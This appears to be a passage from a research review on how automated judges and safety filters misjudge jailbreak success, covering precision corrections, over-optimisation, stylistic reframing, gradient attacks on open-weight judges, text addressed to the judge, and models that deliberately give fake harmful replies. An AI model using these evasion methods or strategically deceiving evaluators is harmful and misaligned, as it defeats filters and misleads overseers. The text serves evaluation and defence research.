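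Schwinn and colleagues also tracked replies over the course of several attacks. Human ratings of harmfulness stayed largely flat as the optimisation went on, which they took as a sign that the attacks may exploit noise in the judge. Their data make that reading doubtful, because successfully exploiting a judge should have raised its scores, and the judges' scores did not rise consistently either. In an appendix, they offer a simpler explanation, which is that the attacks mainly stop the model from refusing, and it had already stopped refusing in most of the replies they examined.

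### How far the near-chance result extends

The researchers had people label only replies that StrongREJECT's judge had already called harmful, so the sample contains few of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. A judge's accuracy on this sample is therefore not its accuracy on all the replies in an experiment, let alone on ordinary traffic. The sample also can't be used to estimate how often StrongREJECT's judge misses harm.

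The sample is well suited to estimating how many of the successes in a reported attack success rate are real, because it consists of exactly the replies that StrongREJECT's judge counted as successes. People called 1,437 of the 6,642 replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, which would put the judge's precision at about 22%. Always answering "harmless" would be 78% accurate on this sample, so a judge with 50% accuracy does worse than a constant answer.

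Those counts may be unreliable because they contradict the percentages that the paper prints for them, and the abstract and main text give different totals of labels. The abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, still gives 6,642. The raters also assessed only whether a reply complied with the request, not whether its technical content was correct. A recipe from the bakery's chatbot could count as a leak even if it gave the wrong flour and proving time. The share of replies that would help someone may therefore be lower than the share labelled harmful.

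Judges perform much better on other human-labelled collections. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judges on two collections. On the first, which had 400 replies including refusals, HarmBench's trained judge agreed with people 88.3% of the time. JADES, a judge that splits each request into weighted sub-questions, had the highest agreement, at 92.3%.

The second collection is more relevant to the audit because it has no refusals. It contains 330 replies from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks. People labelled 73 of the replies (22%) successful, almost the same share as in the audit's counts. JADES judged 95.2% of these 330 replies correctly, and an LLM judge following StrongREJECT's instructions judged 93.0% correctly. So the absence of refusals cannot by itself explain accuracies near 50%.

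Several other differences might explain the different results. The audit sampled replies that one judge had already accepted, rightly or wrongly. Its replies also came from different models, and Mu ran the LLM judges on a newer language model. The two projects may also have distinguished partial from real help differently. Mu adds that each collection came from a project that had also proposed one of the six judges, which could favour that judge, although JADES did best on both collections.

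Even a judge with high accuracy can overstate how often attacks succeed. A judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark classified 85.5% of the second collection correctly, but its precision was only 64.7%. Mu's figures imply that it flagged 85 replies as harmful and was correct about 55 of them. It wrongly flagged about 12% of harmless replies. If that rate held over ten attempts on each request and the errors were independent, roughly 70% of requests with no real success would show at least one false success.

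Judges seem to do better when a successful attack has a visible effect. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) counted an attack on an AI agent as successful only if it produced a specified effect; merely repeating malicious content did not count. People checked equal numbers of judged successes and judged failures for each of two judges, and agreed with 94% and 98% of the verdicts. Every disagreement was a false positive, and judged successes made up only half the sample, so the judges' precision was 88% and 96%.

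These results suggest that a judge that looks accurate on one collection of replies can have very low precision on another, and that nobody can tell which is the case without labelling some of the replies being judged. They don't support the broader claim that judges are generally no better than coin flips.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest choosing requests that are easier to judge. Keeping only the 41 requests on which judges did best raised average accuracy from 57% to 70% (a caption gives the starting figure as 53%). Some of that gain is probably due to selection, because the researchers used the same labels to identify the easy requests and to measure the improvement, although they checked that the pattern held across models and attacks. A benchmark made only of easily judged requests also leaves out harms that are hard to recognise.

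### Correcting a reported success rate

If people have labelled a sample of the judged successes, the simplest correction is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{corrected}} \approx \text{ASR}_{\text{reported}} \times \text{precision}$$

Correcting a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 80% for a precision of 0.3 reduces it to 24%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that samples many replies per request had the highest reported ASR and the lowest corrected ASR. Sampling more replies creates more chances for a false positive, and under the OR rule a single false positive is enough to count the attack as a success. Gao recommends publishing the corrected rate next to the raw one.

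The correction removes false positives but does not recover harmful cases that a judge missed. It works acceptably for Gao's trained judge, which missed few such cases, but does not help with the LLM judges that missed most of them.

Precision also depends on the base rate, so a figure from one experiment may not suit another. A correction that uses both error rates avoids this. Let $r$ be the judge's recall, $f$ its false positive rate and $\theta$ the true share of harmful replies. The judge will flag a share

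$$p = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this result, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper. Gao's trained judge has $r = 0.974$ and $f$ of about 0.16. If it flags 50% of the replies in a new experiment, the estimator puts the true share of harmful replies at about 42%, and multiplying the flagged share by the judge's precision of 0.835 gives the same answer. If it flags 20%, the estimator gives 5%, while multiplying by precision gives 17%. The 17% figure is too high because Gao measured that precision on a collection where harm was much more common, at about 45%.

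*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the better formula becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when a judge is near chance. With $r = 0.55$ and $f = 0.50$, an error of one percentage point in $p$ shifts the estimate by 20 points. Reusing the same $r$ and $f$ for several models also assumes that the judge errs equally often on all of them, but the audit found large differences between models and attacks. Researchers who want a trustworthy correction therefore need fresh labels for each combination of model and attack they report.

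### Collecting several positives

Both corrections give an average over replies, while ASR normally counts requests. A request with five judged successes is stronger evidence of a jailbreak than a request with one, yet the simple correction multiplies both by the same precision. If each positive is real with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ positives is real is

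$$1-(1-q)^k$$

The accumulation formula also applies here, with true positives in place of errors. For $q = 0.3$ and $k = 5$, it gives $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. Discounting such a request to 30% would greatly understate the evidence that the chatbot gave harmful help at least once.

Schwinn and colleagues advise evaluators to collect several positives per request instead of stopping at the first. In their data, a single positive from the method that samples many replies gave little confidence that the model had really failed, and evaluators needed considerably more to be sure.

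Extra positives add less evidence when the judge repeats its errors. Suppose that for 30% of the bakery's test requests, every flagged reply contains the house recipe, and for the other 70%, every flagged reply contains only a plain white loaf recipe. Precision is still 0.3, but after five positives on one request, the chance of a real leak is still 30%, the same as after one. Five near-identical replies therefore deserve hardly more weight than one, and a person would learn more by reading one of them than from the judge's next four verdicts.

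## When a search satisfies the judge without producing harm

In judge exploitation, the judge wrongly flags a growing share of harmless replies as the search goes on, just as the error rate rose when the bakery's automated tester drifted towards plain white loaves. Random errors don't increase this way. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies at random is as likely to flag one on the thousandth attempt as on the first.

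To tell whether a search is exploiting the judge's errors or hitting them by chance, people can identify some harmless replies from early and late in the search. If the judge wrongly flags both groups equally often, its false positives are due to chance, but if it flags the late ones more often, the search has probably moved towards replies that the judge misclassifies.

### Harm plus error

Suppose a judge's score is a simple sum:

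$$\text{score} = \text{harm} + \text{error}$$

Harm is how much the reply would really help an attacker, and error is everything else that moves the score. Let the two be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The program sees only the sum. When it picks the reply with the best score, it picks partly for harm and partly for error, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how the lead divides. With both means at zero, it is

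$$\mathbb{E}[\text{harm} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{Var(harm)}}{\text{Var(harm)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

When the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so on average only half of the best reply's lead is real. More searching does not change this fraction, because the formula does not depend on the number of attempts.

| Replies sampled | Score of the best reply | Harm in that reply | Harm a perfect judge would find |
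|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

A larger search does find more harm, but a thousand attempts with this judge produce less harm than a hundred attempts with a perfect judge.

A good safeguard reduces the fraction of the top-scoring reply's lead that reflects real harm, because replies from a chatbot that rarely leaks anything hardly differ in how harmful they are. With a variance of 0.1 for harm and 1 for the judge's error, only 9% of the lead is real, and if the chatbot never leaks, none of it is. Testers should therefore trust the top scores least when the system under test is strongest.

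With normally distributed errors, exploitation wastes effort but never makes the result worse. Rare, large errors can make it worse. Suppose one reply in 1,000 has a feature that adds 10 to its score but no harm. A search of 100 replies will probably miss it. A search of 10,000 will find about ten such replies, and the highest-scoring reply will almost certainly be one of them. Its score will be about 12, but its expected harm will be about 1.1, compared with 2.7 if the judge had no such flaw.

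### Over-optimisation of reward models

Researchers first measured this effect carefully in reward models, which predict how much people will like a reply and which developers use to train chatbots. Searching too hard against such a model eventually makes the replies worse, which is called over-optimisation. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements Gao and colleagues needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then searched against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

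One of their methods was best-of-$n$, in which the program samples $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of searching by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the selected replies depart from what the language model would ordinarily write. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is its square root, the gold score followed the curve

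$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. For illustration, if $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, the peak comes at about 150 replies, and by 60,000 replies a third of the gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 replies and then tested it on up to 60,000, so it was a real prediction.

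Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Because the gold score fell, the errors could not all have been of the harmless, normally distributed kind. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. They also cautioned that their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and that the curve might not hold for models that could.

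The effect also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences follow a curve similar to the one Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning.

The newest work asks how much searching a given amount of training data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

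$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further searching brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. For best-of-$n$, $K$ is close to $\log n - 1$, which implies that the number of attempts a proxy can usefully guide grows roughly in proportion to its training data. The gain itself grows very slowly. Doubling it means raising $M$ to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

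All of these experiments concern general preferences, so the constants do not carry over to harm judges. Searches against harm judges may not follow the same curve either, since the judges' scores did not rise consistently in the attacks that Schwinn and colleagues tracked. Most of the evidence on harm judges instead shows which errors a search could find and what kinds of reply trigger them.

### Compliance without content

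In StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues set out to explain why so many papers claimed success rates near 100%. One earlier study had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4, but when they tried to reproduce it, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then had five people rate 1,361 replies from 17 jailbreak methods, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They compared the median ratings with the scores of nine automated judges, six of which appear here.

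| Judge | Average score minus human score | Agreement with people on the ranking of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Search for phrases of refusal | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| LLM judge asked whether the model refused | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| LLM judge asked how harmful the reply is | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's trained judge | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT's LLM judge | +0.01 | 0.85 |

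The last column is a rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. The search for refusal phrases overrated the methods and also tended to rank the less harmful ones higher, so a tester choosing between methods would have done better to pick at random than to use it.

Souly and colleagues suspected that the jailbreaks themselves were making the answers worse. To separate a model's ability from its willingness, they applied 37 methods to a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway. They also applied the methods to harmless exam questions and gave these to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the methods that made safety-trained models most willing to answer tended to lower the quality of the answers. A search that rewards only willingness will therefore tend to find poor answers.

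Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss with questions that have known answers, so that no judge of harm was necessary. They trained or instructed models to refuse school mathematics and biology questions, broke that refusal with eight types of jailbreak, and marked the answers. They define the tax as the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

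The accuracy when jailbroken counts only questions the model answered. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of the school mathematics problems right. The most damaging jailbreak method cut that accuracy by 91%, to about one correct answer in twelve. Other methods barely reduced it. A larger model did not lose less accuracy, and the loss was no greater on harder problems.

For a test closer to a real safeguard, the researchers reworded math problems to mention crimes, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them without being specially trained to. Two methods got it to answer more than 99% of these problems, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%. All the models date from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much accuracy would fall today.

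Unlike Souly and colleagues, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a method succeeded and how much it damaged the answers. Some methods did almost no damage, which shows that a jailbreak can succeed without making the answers less useful to an attacker. An attacker who can measure correctness can look for such a method.

### Malicious tone and invented facts

A language model can also give a fluent, detailed and false answer because it lacks the correct information. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) concluded that many apparent jailbreaks were such hallucinations. StrongREJECT's judge gave an average score of only 0.04 to replies that people considered worthless, but a convincing fabrication is harder for it to catch because it gives credit for being convincing. The version of its instructions printed by Nguyen and colleagues also tells it to "Err on the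 side of giving higher scores" when the choice between two ratings is close.

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*. They started from 50 handwritten pairs of harmful questions and answers and replaced the facts in the answers with invented ones while keeping the malicious tone. They prepared 100 pairs at each of five levels of replacement, from none to complete. They found that existing LLM judges tended to base their verdicts on toxic language, whereas verdicts based on content should have stopped being "harmful" as the facts disappeared.

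They also questioned four language models directly about drug production, weapons and financial fraud. In open questions, the models produced between 17% and 28% of the expected keywords. On true-or-false questions, they were right 62% to 67% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Yet GPT-4, acting as a judge, had found that six jailbreak methods got harmful answers to nearly every request in a popular benchmark. The contrast is suggestive but loose, because the two measurements used mostly different models and the keyword count misses correct answers that are worded differently. Partial knowledge can also help someone who already has the rest.

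Whether an invented answer is a false positive depends on the definition of harm. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of definitions. The broadest counts any reply that should have been a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the reply is wrong. The narrowest requires the reply to be relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. A company that never wants its chatbot to go along with a harmful request can reasonably choose the broadest definition. Someone estimating how many people a jailbreak could endanger needs the narrowest, and a judge that scores replies by their tone will mislead them.

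### Deliberately wrong replies

A guarded model may also produce false positives on purpose. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave more than 80 models harmful requests and let them choose between refusing, complying, and pretending to comply by giving a subtly wrong reply. Many models often pretended to comply. The rate varied widely, even between models from the same company, and did not correlate significantly with general capability.

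In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write such fakes and tested them on eight judges, including HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's. The fakes fooled all eight, and more capable models wrote fakes that scored higher. Meta's original Llama Guard did best, but the researchers attribute this to its tendency to label few things harmful, which also makes it miss much real harm.

Showing that a harmful-looking reply is wrong normally takes an expert. Panfilov and colleagues avoided this by using crime-themed mathematics problems that Nikolić and colleagues had created. Models instructed to deceive gave wrong answers to problems they could otherwise solve. The researchers then tried to detect the deliberate errors with an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 96% on one model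 but averaged 49% over eight models, and the probe failed on the smallest ones. On three of the larger models, it also flagged over 99% of the fake replies to harmful requests and under 5% of replies to ordinary requests.

Both experiments gave the models the idea of pretending, so they don't establish how often models do it unprompted. There are scattered reports that some do. Panfilov and colleagues cite red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic in which a model seemed to go along with a jailbreak but gave a safe answer, which the automated evaluation misjudged.

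An automated attack on a model instructed to give fake harmful replies quickly found replies that HarmBench's judge scored as harmful. The attack had succeeded by the attacker's own measure, but the probe classified 96% of those replies as fake.

### What rubric graders fix

A rubric grader checks a reply for specific details instead of judging how harmful it seems overall. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies in *GuidedBench* and traced misleading conclusions about the attacks to the lack of criteria specific to each request. On the bakery's list of twelve details, a menacing speech about bread scores zero, and an invented flour earns no point, however confident the recipe sounds. The grader needs no baking expertise because the list's writer supplied it.

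That person is also the main expense, because they have to write a correct list for every request in the test. Language models are of limited help because, according to *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026), they are very likely to refuse to write reference answers to harmful questions.

Checking a reply against a list of details also can't show whether the reply would work. A recipe with eleven correct details and a fatal mistake in the twelfth scores 11 out of 12. A reply may also earn points for steps given in the wrong order, or for naming six possible proving times when one is right but the reader can't tell which. In the bug-bounty programme run by Sharma and colleagues, some participants gained points by obtaining longer replies, which were more likely to satisfy the rubric whether or not they contained more harmful detail.

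The grader could deduct points for wrong statements and check the order of the steps. This would bring it closer to the strict definition of a successful jailbreak, but it would also make it miss some harmful replies. For example, an experienced baker can recognise and ignore one absurd oven temperature in an otherwise correct recipe, so the stricter grader would score the recipe too low for that baker.

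### Whether a bad judge protects the public

If an attacker's judge is so easy to satisfy, its unreliability might itself be a safeguard. The attacker would stop at a useless reply and believe that the attack had worked. For this to protect the public, five things must hold:

1. The attacker relies on the judge to tell useful replies from useless ones.
2. The judge's errors lead the search to useless replies.
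3. The attacker has no affordable way to notice.
4. Acting on a useless reply does no harm.
5. The same errors do not mislead the defender.

The argument fails for malicious code because an attacker can run a program and see whether it does what they wanted, which makes the third premise false. Suppose only 4% of the replies that the judge accepts are genuine, which is the share the probe left in the experiment with the faking model. If the genuine replies turn up at random, the attacker needs to test 25 on average to find one, and can automate the testing. The attacker can also use the test instead of the unreliable judge in the next search, so the first premise no longer holds either.

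Instructions in chemistry or biology are a better case for the argument. Panfilov and colleagues point out that neither non-experts nor weaker language models can verify a chemical recipe from a leading model. A novice could find out only by trying it, which is slow and expensive, though a specialist might see the mistake at once. The fourth premise is doubtful here, because a faulty procedure with dangerous materials can injure the person who follows it and anyone nearby. The second premise isn't guaranteed either, because in the model of harm plus error, an unreliable judge slows the search but the best reply still becomes more harmful with more attempts.

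The fifth premise is the weakest, because attackers and defenders often use the same judges. A defender who believes an inflated success rate may abandon a safeguard that works. Defenders who own the model can run probes on its activations, which outsiders can do only if the model's weights are public. But those probes failed on some models, and someone has to validate them first on questions with known answers.

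Panfilov and colleagues considered whether developers should encourage models to mislead attackers. They saw one benefit in this. Attackers would have to search for useful replies instead of merely compliant ones, and usefulness is harder to measure. But they advised against it because the protection might be temporary and give developers false confidence, and the dishonesty might spread to subjects where nobody wants it.

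Answering flagged requests with convincing falsehoods instead of refusals would also harm ordinary users. Of the 500 exchanges in a million that the filter flagged, 410 were harmless, so 410 people would receive wrong information in reply to a legitimate question. Unlike users who are refused, they would not know they had anything to complain about.

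## Why harmful text can pass as harmless

A miss helps the attacker, unlike a false positive. Most of the misses researchers have studied have one of six causes, and an attacker who recognises the cause of one miss can often produce more like it.

| Cause | How the miss arises | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Tone over content | The classifier reacts to how a text sounds more than to what it contains | Training or instructions that direct it to the content |
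| Unfamiliar style or language | The text is unlike the examples from which the classifier learned | More varied training examples |
| Missing context | The text is harmful only in combination with something the classifier did not read | An exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request |
| Harm spread over several messages | Each message is harmless, but together they are not | Monitoring for patterns across many requests |
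| Text that addresses the judge | The judge treats part of the reply as an instruction to itself | A judge trained only to classify |
| Open weights | An attacker can compute which changes will lower the score | Keeping the weights private |

Better training can't fix all of these causes, because sometimes the classifier lacks the information it needs. If a customer names a blend of flours and the bakery's chatbot confirms it, a filter that reads only the confirmation can't determine whether part of the secret recipe has leaked. Similarly, a rival can collect the recipe's twelve details in twelve separate conversations, so that no single reply contains the recipe. Open weights are a different kind of cause, because they make existing weaknesses much easier to find rather than creating new ones.

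### Style and framing

Eiras and colleagues tested how much style alone can change a judge's verdict. They took 100 replies, half of them labeled harmful by a majority of three human raters, and had a language model rewrite each one in three neutral styles without changing its meaning. Humans then labeled the rewrites without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels matched in at least 99% of cases, so almost every additional miss was the judge's mistake. In a separate test, Eiras and colleagues altered the replies in three ways meant to fool the judges but kept the harmful content. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each of four trained judges missed.

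| Judge | Ordinary replies | Worst of three styles | Worst of three deliberate alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's trained judge | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 4% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

Style had its largest effect on HarmBench's judge, raising its miss rate by 0.24, which means it missed 12 more of the 50 harmful replies in the test. But a change of style doesn't always help an attacker. Style hardly affected Llama Guard 3, and one of the three styles made all four judges slightly more accurate.

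The deliberate alterations did more damage. According to the paper's abstract, they could make some judges miss every harmful reply, but in the results only WildGuard missed them all, labelling all 100 replies harmless. HarmBench's judge seems the most resistant in the table, partly because the alterations were mild. When the researchers applied one of them more extensively, that judge's miss rate rose to 94%.

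These alterations require control over the text of the reply. A developer who wants a model to look safe in an evaluation has that control. Someone attacking a live filter would first have to get the guarded chatbot to produce the altered reply. Eiras and colleagues thought this was probably feasible for some models but did not test it.

Gao ran a similar test on the four judges whose recall had differed widely. Gao took the harmful replies each judge had caught and added harmless framing in four ways, again without changing the harmful text. The last column below is calculated from Gao's figures.

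| Judge | Caught, of about 270 harmful replies | Verdicts that at least one framing flipped | Share of all harmful replies caught despite every framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's trained judge | 263 | 3.4% | 94% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 57% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 83% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 100% | 0% |

Two people then read 80 of the flipped replies. They disagreed on five, but after settling those disagreements, they judged that all 80 were still harmful. In two of the five, the framing had misled one of the readers as well.

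The gap between the trained judge and the others is large, but it's weak evidence about LLM judges in general. As in Gao's accuracy comparison, the LLM judges were small, their instructions were untuned, and the single dataset favoured the trained judge. Gao also ran the judges in a compressed 4-bit form and showed them only the first 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) of a reply. The 100% flip rate rests on only 16 replies, because that judge caught just 16 of the 270 harmful ones. A judge that misses so many is useless even without an attack, so its flip rate hardly matters.

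Three months later, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) published a broader check, *Style Over Substance*, which tested eight judges, including several commercial models, on 600 replies with nine fixed framings. For most of the judges, they also measured how often the verdict changed when the judge read the same text again, and they treated a flip rate as meaningful only if it clearly exceeded that noise. For DeepSeek-Chat, the noise was 4.8%, larger than the effect of any framing.

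The framings had little effect on most judges. In Gao's test, one framing had flipped between 39% and 88% of the LLM judges' correct verdicts. A similar framing in this test flipped 19.9% for GPT-4o-mini, 8.3% for Llama Guard 4 and 3.5% or less for the other language models, including 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A different framing flipped 12.3% for Llama Guard 4. No framing flipped more than 1.2% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is less than its noise of 1.5%.

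Zhou and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini different scoring instructions, modelled on StrongREJECT's, to ignore tone and grade only usable harmful content. The flip rate fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original instructions had already included a general warning to grade content and not tone, so such a warning isn't always enough. The result also supports Gao's suspicion that untuned instructions partly explain why the LLM judges did poorly.

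Asking the same judge several times helped much less. With a majority vote over three readings, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell only to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 was even more consistent. When it wrongly passed a reply once, it nearly always passed that reply on every reading. An attacker who finds such a framing can therefore rely on it to keep working.

The errors also clustered by subject. The most damaging framing flipped none of GPT-4o-mini's 17 correct verdicts on malware but over 40% of its verdicts on disinformation and on sexual content. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmful computer code is easier to distinguish from the framing around it than harmful prose is. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly concludes that language models recognise explicit harm such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance,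 where a dangerous answer may sound sensible. That study had no reference labels, so it couldn't measure how often the models missed harmful text.

*Style Over Substance* reports low flip rates, but a classifier supplied the original labels, and people checked only a sample of 145 items. More importantly, the test was not adaptive, because the researchers fixed their framings in advance.

### An attacker with the weights

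Gao's trained judge withstood both the framings and a simple search. A program with access to the judge's score, limited to a fixed library of framings, flipped one of 15 correct verdicts. Gao then computed gradients from the judge's public weights, and an automated search using them flipped 21 of 30 confident, correct verdicts without changing the harmful text.

That is 70%, with a wide 95% confidence interval (54% to 86%) because there were only 30 cases. Successful searches averaged about 21 steps, and Gao stopped every search after 50, so longer searches would probably have flipped some of the nine remaining verdicts.

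The result applies directly to any judge or filter that people can download. Gao did not test whether the same changes would also fool a private filter. Evaluations are already at risk, because most published jailbreak success rates come from publicly named judges, often with public weights. A defence optimised against such a judge could achieve a low attack success rate without blocking any harmful text.

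### Judges that misread their task

An LLM judge receives its instructions and the reply it grades in one stream of text, and it can confuse the two. Eiras and colleagues tested a general-purpose judge, Atla's Selene Mini, on replies that contained text addressed to the judge. Its miss rate rose from 6% to 90%. The same text raised the miss rates of the four trained judges by at most two percentage points, presumably because training a model for a single task makes it less likely to follow other instructions.

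The text made the judge almost exactly reverse its verdicts. The judge labelled 45 of the 50 harmful replies harmless, but it also labelled 45 of the 50 harmless replies harmful, raising its false positive rate from 16% to 90%. This contradicts the usual description of the result, that the text persuaded the judge to call everything safe. Swapping the two labels would have restored accuracy to 90%, about what it was before. This suggests that the judge could still tell the replies apart but mixed up the meanings of its two labels. In a filter, the reversal would be just as bad as calling everything safe, but a tester could detect it easily by including a few replies whose correct labels are known.

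A judge's safety training can also interfere with its grading. Developers train general language models to avoid harmful material, but a judge has to read such material closely and describe it accurately. If the judge refuses to grade a reply, the tester has to decide how to count the refusal. A program that counts anything other than a clear "harmful" as harmless will miss every harmful reply that the judge refuses to grade.

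The direct evidence for this problem is thin. *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on safety in African languages, reports from initial experiments that the safety-first design of many language models can make them less suitable as judges, particularly in languages with little training data. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues assert that a judge faces the same conflicts as the model it grades, but they did not measure the effect. In their pilot study, three leading models scored every reply in 15 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5, and any two of them gave the same score only 41% to 60% of the time. They disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was firm or polite, and were unanimous about all four replies that counted as jailbreaks. The study also compared the models' scores for their own replies with their scores for other models' replies, but it had too few conversations to find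 a difference.

Switching languages doesn't always make a judge unreliable either. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a recent Claude model graded replies in several forms, some of them in Chinese. Its verdicts on harmful compliance agreed closely with human ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Its reliability was stable across the forms. But Chinese is among the languages with the most training data, so this result doesn't contradict the warning in *AfriGuard* about languages with little training data.

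### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar text

Lowering the threshold catches only missed texts that score just below it. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.4 catches a text that scores 0.45. Catching one that scores 0.02 would require a threshold so low that it would produce an enormous number of false positives.

A classifier's scores are well calibrated if, among all the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, 90% are correct. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured how far nine trained classifiers depart from this on 12 datasets. They sorted each classifier's $N$ verdicts into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, compared each group's accuracy with its average confidence, and averaged the gaps:

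$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

ECE stands for expected calibration error. If the bakery's filter gave 100 verdicts with 95% confidence and 60 were correct, its ECE would be 35%.

The best classifier for requests, WildGuard, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4%, and the best for replies, MD-Judge, had 11.4%. Liu and colleagues regard anything above 10% as poor. Three of the four classifiers whose scores they plotted gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Many of the harmful texts these classifiers missed therefore probably scored near zero, too low for any reasonable threshold to catch.

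Calibration became worse on requests that contained jailbreaks. WildGuard's F1 score on them was 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. Liu and colleagues rightly present this as a further sign of unreliability, but most of the calibration error can't be overconfidence. With that F1 score, at most about 13% of the verdicts can be wrong, and overconfidence can't add more than that share to the ECE. The rest must come from verdicts that were correct more often than WildGuard's confidence implied. An operator who used that confidence to choose which requests to review would have been misled, because it was too high for some verdicts and too low for others.

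Performance also depended on which chatbot wrote the reply. The original Llama Guard's F1 score ranged from 44.4% on replies from Llama 2 to 74.6% on replies from Koala, an older open chatbot. Liu and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on replies from a single source, since classifiers trained on replies from several chatbots handled the variety better. A company's filter may therefore become less effective when the company replaces its chatbot with a new model.

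Some remedies adjust the scores after training. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant, which moves all its scores towards 0.5 if the constant is greater than 1. Contextual calibration measures the classifier's bias on an empty input and corrects every score for it. Both reduced calibration error in many cases, but temperature scaling raised MD-Judge's average ECE from 11.4% to 14.5%, and contextual calibration raised WildGuard's on requests from 14.4% to 24.1%.

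Neither remedy can do much to reduce misses. With only two possible verdicts, both methods leave the order of the scores unchanged, so a harmful text that scored below a harmless one still does. An operator could get the same verdicts by moving the threshold. Adjusted scores are easier to interpret as probabilities, but the classifier is no better at distinguishing harmful text from harmless text.

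A request can supply context that a classifier needs to judge the reply, but Liu and colleagues also found that classifiers may rely on it too much. They gave three versions of Llama Guard real requests with a blank in place of the reply. After harmless requests, the classifiers rated the blank about 63% likely to be safe. After harmful requests, that fell to between 16% and 29%, even though a blank reply is harmless. This reliance on the request produces false positives. It might also cause misses when a harmful reply follows an innocent-looking request, but the experiment did not test that.

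### Whether any filter could catch everything

The misses described so far belong to particular classifiers. Two groups of computer scientists have argued that, whatever the classifier, developers can't remove all its misses by fixing them one by one. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) offer three arguments, which depend on different assumptions.

Their first concerns computer programs, which are among the things a chatbot can write:

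1. Whether a program is harmful depends on what it does when it runs.
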